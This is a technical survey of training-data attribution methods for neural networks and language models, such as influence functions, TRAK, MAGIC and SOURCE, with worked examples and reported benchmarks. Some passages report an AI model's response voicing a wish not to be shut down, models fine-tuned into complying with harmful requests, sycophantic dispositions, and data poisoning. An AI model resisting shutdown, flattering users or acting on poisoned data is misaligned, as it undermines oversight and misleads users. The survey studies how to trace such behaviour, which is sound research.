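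A point's share of the curvature is called its *leverage*, $h$. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that in linear regression the actual change equals the estimate divided by $1-h$. The error is therefore small for a typical point in a large dataset but large for a high-leverage outlier. They also proved that an influence function can fail to find the single most influential example, even in linear regression.

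The three changes to the data also give different results here. Increasing the weight of (2, 6) by 1% raises $\theta$ by 0.0033, matching the influence function's estimate. Removing the point lowers $\theta$ by three times the estimate. Replacing it with a second copy of (1, 2) lowers $\theta$ by 0.83, twice the estimate of 0.42.

Groups of examples cause a further problem because an influence function simply adds up the individual effects. Removing (1, 1) and (1, 2) together raises $\theta$ by 0.50, although removing each separately raises it by only 0.30 and 0.10. For $c$ identical copies of an example, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has

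$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With two copies that each have a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6. This matters for dispositions, since thousands of similar dialogues might teach a model to flatter, and removing any one of them could leave the habit almost unchanged. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two examples changes the query less than removing one.

Real groups of training examples can be easier to rank by their effect than these cases suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, each group containing up to a quarter of the data, and retrained simple classifiers. The estimated effects were usually too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The paper also constructs counterexamples, so a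 good ranking isn't guaranteed.

### What breaks in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, but neither is true of a language model. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

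- **Warm start.** An influence function describes small movements around the finished weights, while retraining starts again from the initial ones. When many solutions fit the data, the two can lead to different solutions, as in the two-weight model that gradient descent trained from (0, 0) and (3, 0). *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, compares the estimate to fine-tuning near the final weights.
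- **Proximity.** If the loss is flat in some direction, its curvature there is zero and $H$ has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This is equivalent to penalizing the new weights for moving away from the old ones.
- **Non-convergence.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If they continued without the example, the model would also change because of the extra training, which has nothing to do with that example.
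- **Linearization.** The formula extends a straight line from the effect of a tiny change in weight to the effect of full removal. This caused the error for (2, 6).
- **Solver error.** Software can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

The first three accounted for most of the difference in every neural network the researchers tested. In a small two-layer transformer, non-convergence contributed the most. Linearization and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller, though linearization error rose sharply when the researchers removed more data at once.

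Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They named its answer the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It starts from the finished weights $\theta^s$ and finds the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term keeps the weights close to those of the finished model. Together, the terms describe how the finished model would change if it partly unlearned $z$ while keeping its other predictions as stable as possible.

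In tests on handwritten digits, influence estimates matched the PBRF much more closely than they matched the results of retraining. For a small fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished weights and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Each comparison covered only 20 removed examples, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the estimates correlated best with the PBRF for all five networks.

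*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target for language models. This is a sensible target for finding mislabeled examples or the documents a finished model relies on for an answer. However, a developer deciding what to filter before pretraining needs to know what a model trained from scratch without a document would learn, since it might learn the same habit from other text.

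### Replacing the Hessian with something cheaper

The simplest score drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, $\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)$. One SGD step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so it changes $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints from throughout training. This gives some credit to examples that mattered early, but it treats each step's effect as permanent, even if later training reverses it.

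Other methods approximate the curvature. LiSSA computes $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ iteratively, where $G$ is a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that an accurate result often takes thousands of iterations.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the repetition by treating the layers of the network separately. For each layer it records how the inputs vary together, in a matrix $A$, and how the gradients at the outputs vary together, in a matrix $Y$. It then approximates the layer's curvature by combining the two:

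$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes Y$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $Y$ together have 34 million. EK-FAC finds the main directions of these two matrices and then measures the gradients' actual variation along each combined direction, which corrects part of the error.

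Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their calculation assumes that EK-FAC's directions are exactly right and that its only errors are in the curvature along them. More computation can keep reducing LiSSA's error, but not EK-FAC's once the approximation is complete.

TrackStar adapts the gradient product to pretraining corpora, where storing a full gradient for each document is impractical. It divides each gradient by Adam's running estimate of its typical size, compresses it with a random projection and applies a rough correction for curvature. It then scales every result to length one, so the score is a cosine similarity. Scaling keeps unusual documents with huge gradients from ranking first for every query, but the score no longer estimates the size of a document's effect.

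### Learning the effects from retrained models

*Datamodels* use actual retraining. A researcher trains many models on random subsets $S$ of the data, records the query for each, and fits

$$f(S)\approx b+\sum_{z\in S}\tau_z$$

The coefficient $\tau_z$ is the average effect of including $z$, and $b$ is a constant. Data Shapley values also rely on repeated retraining but average over subsets differently. Neither approach needs a Hessian or a converged model, but both take too many training runs to use on large models.

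TRAK is designed to estimate similar coefficients with far fewer runs. It treats the network near its final weights as a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by a random projection. The influence calculation then needs only a small matrix. TRAK averages the scores over several trained networks to reduce the noise from any one seed. Its main weakness is the linear approximation, since a network's gradients can change a lot during training.

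### Following an example through the run

*Unrolling* drops the assumption of a minimum and follows an example's effect through the actual training steps. Let $r_t$ be the estimated effect on the weights, after $t$ steps, of removing $z$. For SGD with batches of $B$ examples, it changes at each step according to

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature on that batch, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the last term appears only if the batch contains $z$.

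Suppose the three-point model continues training from $\theta=2.5$ on all three points at once, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the example is (1, 1). The average curvature is 2 and the example's gradient is 1.5, so each step multiplies $r$ by 0.8 and adds 0.05. Starting from zero, $r$ reaches 0.22 after ten steps and then approaches 0.25, the influence function's estimate.

The factor of 0.8 also determines how quickly later training erases the example's effect. After ten steps without the example, 11% of the effect would remain, compared with 98% in a direction with a curvature of 0.02. An early document can therefore have a lasting effect, but mainly in directions where later data hardly constrain the weights.

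Exact unrolling traditionally required storing every intermediate state. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact application to a network with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps, the effect of an example along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is then proportional to

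$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

When the curvature $\sigma$ is high, this expression is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. When $\sigma$ is near zero, $1/\sigma$ becomes very large, but this expression never exceeds $\eta K$ because the weights can move only so far in $K$ steps. Damping with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$ has nearly the same effect, which justifies a value for a constant that researchers otherwise tune by hand.

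SOURCE can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments, while an ordinary influence function has to pool their data as if the final weights were best for both. In tests on models with up to 120 million weights, SOURCE usually predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC did. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or used two datasets in sequence. It still relies on EK-FAC to estimate the curvature, and it is less accurate when gradients change quickly within a segment.

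### Exact gradients through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on the weight given to each example. An algorithm called REPLAY then works backward from the query to the first training step, recomputing intermediate states instead of storing them all.

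The MAGIC paper tested its method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and calculating the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test example. This correlation is called the *linear datamodeling score*, and a score of 1 means a perfect ranking. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, where the earlier methods did no better than chance.

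Part of that gap comes from the choice of test. Methods such as TRAK are designed to predict the average outcome over many seeds, while MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out with its seed held fixed. Removing a random 1% of the data is also a mild change, and MAGIC's scores fell when the share removed rose to 20%. A developer investigating sycophancy would want to remove a group of similar dialogues, whose combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

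MAGIC also needs training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a proportionately small effect on the result. Many standard training setups aren't smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running times hardly grow with more queries, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

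*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that needs fewer backward passes because one pass can measure any weighted sum of queries. SPELL measures a few such sums and reconstructs the individual scores from them. With 50 passes for 500 test images, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.34, far below the 0.91 that MAGIC reached with 500 passes. With 100 passes, SPELL reached 0.45.

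This compromise may be unnecessary for tracing a disposition. A model's average tendency to agree over 500 prompts, for example, is already a weighted sum, so a single exact pass gives the influence of every training example on it. Separate scores for each prompt are needed only to explain why the model agrees on some prompts and not others.

The table gives the core of each formula, without constant factors. $g_f$ is the gradient of the query, $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and $\phi$ is a compressed gradient.

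| Method | Score for example $z$ | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | $g_f\cdot g_z$ | One gradient per example | Ignores the curvature from other data |
| TracIn | $\sum_k\eta_k\,g_f(\theta_k)\cdot g_z(\theta_k)$ | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Ignores how later steps change an effect |
| EK-FAC | $g_f^\top(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$, with $\hat G$ the approximate curvature | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per example | Describes the area around one final checkpoint |
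| TrackStar | Cosine of corrected $\phi_f$ and $\phi_z$ | One compressed gradient per example | Loses the size of the effect |
| Datamodels | Fitted coefficient $\tau_z$ | Many full training runs | Too expensive for large models |
| TRAK | $\phi_f^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,q_z$, with $\Phi$ holding every example's $\phi$ and $q_z$ the model's error on $z$ | One gradient per example for each of several models | Treats the network as linear |
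| SOURCE | $g_f^\top$ times the effects of $z$ carried forward from each segment | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | Assumes steady gradients within a segment |
| MAGIC | $\partial f/\partial w_z$, with $w_z$ the weight of $z$ | Three to five training runs per query | Needs smooth training and a new pass for each query |

### When the result is a distribution of models

Fixing the seed makes an exact answer possible, but retraining on the same data usually produces a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as a random draw from a distribution of models. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it. That difference could be in the mean, the variance or the overall shape.

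Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its replies whatever the random seed. If a certain document is removed from the training data, half the seeds produce models that flatter in 5% of replies and half produce models that flatter in 35%. The mean is still 20%, so an influence score based on the mean would be zero, even though removing the document made the result much less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs.

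Random variation between training runs also helps explain why influence estimates often poorly match the results of retraining a single model. Suppose the rate of flattery varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and removing a document lowers the mean rate by 0.1 points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, you would need about 20,000 independently seeded runs with the document and 20,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out test is noisy but not invalid.

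They also gave influence functions a new justification. In the three-point model, the unrolled effect converged to the influence function's estimate, and they proved a general version of this result for SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate. If a run approaches a local minimum, the unrolled effect approaches $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ at that minimum, apart from a possible component in directions where the loss is completely flat. When such directions exist, a generalized inverse replaces $H^{-1}$. The loss doesn't have to be convex or have a single minimum, because each run has its own endpoint and its own influence function. Shifting every trained model by its own estimate therefore approximately samples the models that training without the example would produce.

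The theorem has other conditions, including that runs near a minimum converge fast enough and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. It also covers only small changes in an example's weight, so it doesn't remove the error for examples like (2, 6). In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. This supports using influence functions for models near the end of a long run, but language model training often stops well before convergence, where the 2022 decomposition showed a large gap.

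### Why the scores can't measure the role of data as a whole

All these methods vary the data and hold the objective, architecture and optimizer fixed. They can therefore rank documents by influence, but they can't measure how much of a behavior is due to data.

The sum of the influence scores doesn't measure how much the data contributed to a behavior. In the three-point model, the estimated effects are +0.25, +0.08 and −0.33, which add up to zero even though the data had a role in setting $\theta$ to 2.5. The sum is zero at any exact minimum because the gradients there must cancel.

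The technique behind MAGIC can also differentiate with respect to other choices made before training, such as the learning rate. But an effect per unit of learning rate can't be compared directly with an effect per unit of a document's weight, because the units differ. Replacing a transformer with an LSTM is a discrete change, so it has no derivative to compute.

The scores also depend on the architecture. In the model $y=\theta x$, removing (1, 1) raises the prediction for $x=3$ from 7.5 to 8.4. If the model also has an intercept, $y=\theta x+b$, removing the same point lowers the prediction from 10.5 to 10. The example's influence changes sign with the architecture, so it comes from the data and architecture together.

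## Do attribution methods find the data that caused the behavior?

Researchers can test influence scores by training models on different parts of the data and checking whether the behavior changes as the scores predicted. They can also start with a behavior whose source they already know and check whether a method ranks that source first.

### Predict, retrain, compare

The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Ilyas and Engstrom used to test MAGIC. It comes from the paper that introduced the TRAK method, *TRAK* (2023). Researchers draw $m$ random subsets of the training data, $S_1,\dots,S_m$, all the same size, and train a model on each. An attribution method predicts the query's value for a subset by adding up the scores $\tau_z$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the measured values and these predictions:

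$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[f(\theta(S_1)),\dots,f(\theta(S_m))\big],\ \big[\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_1}\tau_z,\dots,\sum_{z\in S_m}\tau_z\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta(S_j)$ is the weights after training on $S_j$. Suppose a method gives examples A, B, C and D scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and researchers train on four pairs (the results are invented):

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
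| A and B | 4 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.5 |
| B and D | 0 | 1.0 |
| C and D | −1 | 0.5 |

The method swapped the top two subsets and ranked the other two correctly, which gives an LDS of 0.8. LDS depends only on the order, so overestimating every effect tenfold would not change the score.

*dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, calculates the LDS from 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. That takes about as much computation as 25 full training runs, far too much for pretraining a large language model. The scores are also often low. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report a peak LDS of about 0.21 for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They blame both the attribution methods and the randomness of retraining, which no method could predict.

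Random subsets also almost never leave out a whole group of similar examples. If a dataset of a million examples includes 10,000 flattering dialogues, a random half will contain about 5,000 of them, usually within 100. A method could therefore have a high LDS and still be wrong about the effect of removing all the flattering dialogues. *Datamodels* (2022) found that which subset size produced better scores depended on the change to the data being predicted.

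### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models analyzed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used the EK-FAC approximation to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a response in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the top-ranked passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared strings of words with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top passages were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

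The researchers also translated this query into Korean and Turkish. The passages that had most influenced the English version were all in English, and their influence on the translations grew considerably with model size. This suggests that larger models learn something more general than wording. But a passage's influence still fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

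No small set of passages explained a typical response. Most of the influence came from a small fraction of the data, but the influence of any one passage was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence, so the models were not reciting individual documents.

These results are estimates, which the team checked against more compute-intensive ways of doing the same calculation. The team did not retrain a 52-billion-parameter model without the top passages, because that would have taken far too much compute. The trend toward abstract influence is therefore good evidence about how the finished models generalize, but weaker evidence about how they would have turned out if trained on other data.

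### Procedures and answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve simple math problems by recalling the answers. For two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

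For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one reasoning problem tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers, whereas each factual question depended on mostly different documents. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 or so documents often included code or mathematics showing how to calculate it. Code was common among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for reasoning.

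Ruis and colleagues checked the method by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell more than when they removed random documents or documents chosen by gradient similarity. They could not do the same for pretraining, so the evidence about procedures comes from the ranking alone.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared passages that state a fact with passages that influence the model's prediction of it. For each of 5,415 facts, they used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they used BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning.

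Retraining the model was not feasible, so they measured influence with a *tail-patch* test. They took one more training step on a retrieved passage, starting from the finished model, and recorded how much the probability of the fact changed.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the fact's probability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
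| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the fact's probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 points for sentences that a dataset listed as stating the fact.

Many of the other passages TrackStar retrieved only helped the model guess the answer. The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The name alone makes an Ethiopian city more likely. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave Amsterdam as a birthplace. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

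The tail-patch test favors TrackStar, because both depend on gradients at the final checkpoint. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may change the model little, so the passage would score badly on the test even if it was the original source. The result still shows that stating a fact and influencing a finished model are different properties. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, so the two properties may overlap more in better models.

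### Removing every sentence with a property

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew which sentences had taught the model a particular behavior. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which their filter found it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and kept only the test questions that the first answered correctly and the second got wrong. Then they checked whether influence scores for the first model ranked the removed sentences highest.

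The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and a parser identified the sentences that contained them. With the two largest training budgets, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. Accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was sentences with "there", which seem easy to learn and may not have been fully removed by the filter.

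Each test question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its last correction. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Best influence method | BM25 |
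|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
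| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Worse |

Keyword search presumably does so well on reflexives because the two sentences differ in a single word, so subtracting one sentence's score from the other's amounts to searching for "himself". With facts, the same subtraction amounts to searching for "France", which mostly finds sentences that never mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

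Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Most of the sentences K-FAC retrieved that lacked the grammatical property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself" because it also matches a pronoun to a boy.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these contained one of the right names. The researchers blame scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Other texts expressed the right relation but for something else, such as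 the capital of a different country.

Even 26% is far better than chance. If 500 of 5 million sentences connected Paris with France, a random choice would find one 0.01% of the time. The factual scores may also be too low. For less common names, the researchers had removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two names, but they counted such sentences as misses when the influence methods retrieved them. Those sentences could have helped the full model learn the fact.

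The factual test is also less reliable because some of its questions probably qualified by luck. A fact qualified if the full model knew it and the filtered model didn't. Filtering reduced accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, and just 52 facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia qualified. The researchers used a single seed for each model, and small models that differ only in their seed often choose different answers. No attribution method could trace those chance differences to the removed sentences.

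### Influential sentences without the construction

A sentence that lacks a construction could help a model learn it, but the precision scores above can't show whether it did. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models of 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by influence using EK-FAC and selected the top 60,000 that did not contain the construction.

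They removed these sentences and trained again with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less.

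The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing another phenomenon's lowered it by only 0.3, so the influential sentences were not just generally useful.

Many of the influential sentences contained part of the construction. For one phenomenon, a model must prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with "herself". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural reflexive pronoun but no clause separating the pronoun from the subject. Influential sentences met the construction's structural conditions more often than random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7 across the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this.

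Sentences with the full construction made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for any phenomenon. By the standard of *Under the Influence*, the rest would be mistakes, yet removing them damaged the model. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that an attribution method has failed.

Removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction had less effect in the five phenomena that had enough such sentences to test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose these sentences at random and the others by influence. The largest losses also tended to be in phenomena the models had barely learned, where a small change in the data might reverse a weak preference. One exception was the word "only", where accuracy had been 82% and the extra loss was 42 points.

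### When influence functions miss an obvious cause

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results with chat models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on a few harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly caused the resulting behavior, since Llama complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture but with fewer than 1% after training on harmless examples alone.

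When half of the training examples were harmful, the best influence method ranked a harmful one first for 95% of Llama's harmful responses. When 8% were harmful, three influence methods did so for only 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the responses, no better than choosing at random. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the training example and the response, did so for 97.7%. It was worse at finding all the harmful examples, and with Mistral and the same mixture, its top choices included only 16.1% of them.

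Li and colleagues offer three explanations. Damping can make the inverse Hessian so close to a multiple of the identity matrix that the correction for curvature has almost no effect. Fine-tuning may not have converged. And changes in the weights may not correspond to changes in behavior, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's weights by the same distance, 0.13.

The last explanation is weak, because an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the query, so two changes of equal size can have opposite effects. A more likely problem is the length of the gradients, which Li and colleagues' formulas leave unscaled. In Chang and colleagues' tests, scaling gradients to length one raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 11.4% to 35.8%. The Llama and Mistral experiments also used LoRA and did not include EK-FAC, so they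 are weak evidence against influence functions in general, but they show that some published methods can miss a cause that is easy to find in other ways.

Developers who use different attribution methods could blame different data for the same behavior. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal representations and shared words produced rankings that had little in common.

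### Data order and optimizer

Rankings of training examples by influence can change even when the data and the method stay the same. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Across several random seeds, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all selected inconsistent sets of important examples.

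Some of this instability may be real, because an image can have a large effect in one run and a small one in another. A score that changes with the effect is accurate for each run, but a developer who wants to remove bad data and retrain needs to know what will happen in the next run.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell, from a model's results, whether an example was in its training data. If removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, the average effect is the same. But the first removal is better for a developer who will train once, and the second is better for one who will train many times and keep the best model. Their method, f-INE, estimates influence from a single run by comparing training steps that include the example with steps that don't. It was more consistent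 across seeds than the older methods, and it detected poisoned examples that had shifted the opinions expressed in Llama 3.1 8B's outputs. However, a single run has only one set of starting weights, so the variation between its steps may not match the variation between runs.

Attribution methods can also err by assuming the wrong optimizer. Those that follow an example's effect through training usually assume SGD, but most language models are trained with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula for AdamW that also tracks the optimizer's running averages. To test it, they left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes.

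| Model and task | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

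The new formula was better in every case, but it still did badly at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, so the effects of documents from early in pretraining should be the hardest to estimate. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the size of the error without retraining, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. For choosing training data, they recommend estimating an example's effect only a few steps ahead, because errors then have less time to build up.

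### Changing an internal mechanism

The query can be a measure of how well part of a model works, instead of text the model writes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced the origins of *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "Ms", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. The researchers used a measure of how well the head does this as the query, and calculated influence using only the head's own weights.

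They then retrained Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters, changing at most 10% of the data around the time the heads normally form. Leaving out the most influential samples delayed the heads, and duplicating those samples made them form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were often highly repetitive text that many developers would filter out, such as LaTeX and XML files or the same four letters over and over.

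The interventions also changed *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which improved when the heads formed sooner and got worse when they formed later. This fits the theory that induction heads matter for in-context learning, though repetitive text might also improve it in some other way.

Removing the influential samples did not prevent the heads from forming. The changed models eventually reached about the same scores as the others, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during the critical period. The selected data therefore affected how quickly the mechanism appeared, but almost any ordinary text was enough to produce it eventually. So an attribution can be correct without identifying data that the behavior needs.

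### Do attributions carry over from small models?

Attribution would take much less compute if developers could trace a behavior in a small model and apply the result to a large one. Chen and colleagues had some success with this. Synthetic text they generated with the patterns found in the 14-million-parameter model's most influential data raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the larger model's own influential data raised it only to 0.521.

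Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models similarly. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured their loss on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. On some tests, this held even when the small models answered no better than chance. For models trained with 370 times less compute, the relationship was much weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

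These results are about whole datasets. Image classifiers were the only models in which the researchers directly tested whether scores for single examples transfer. On ImageNet, scores from models 1,000 times smaller than the target had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The small models' scores were therefore almost as accurate as the target's, but neither set was very accurate. In language models, the researchers used the scores to select pretraining data, and the benefit began to fall when the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute.

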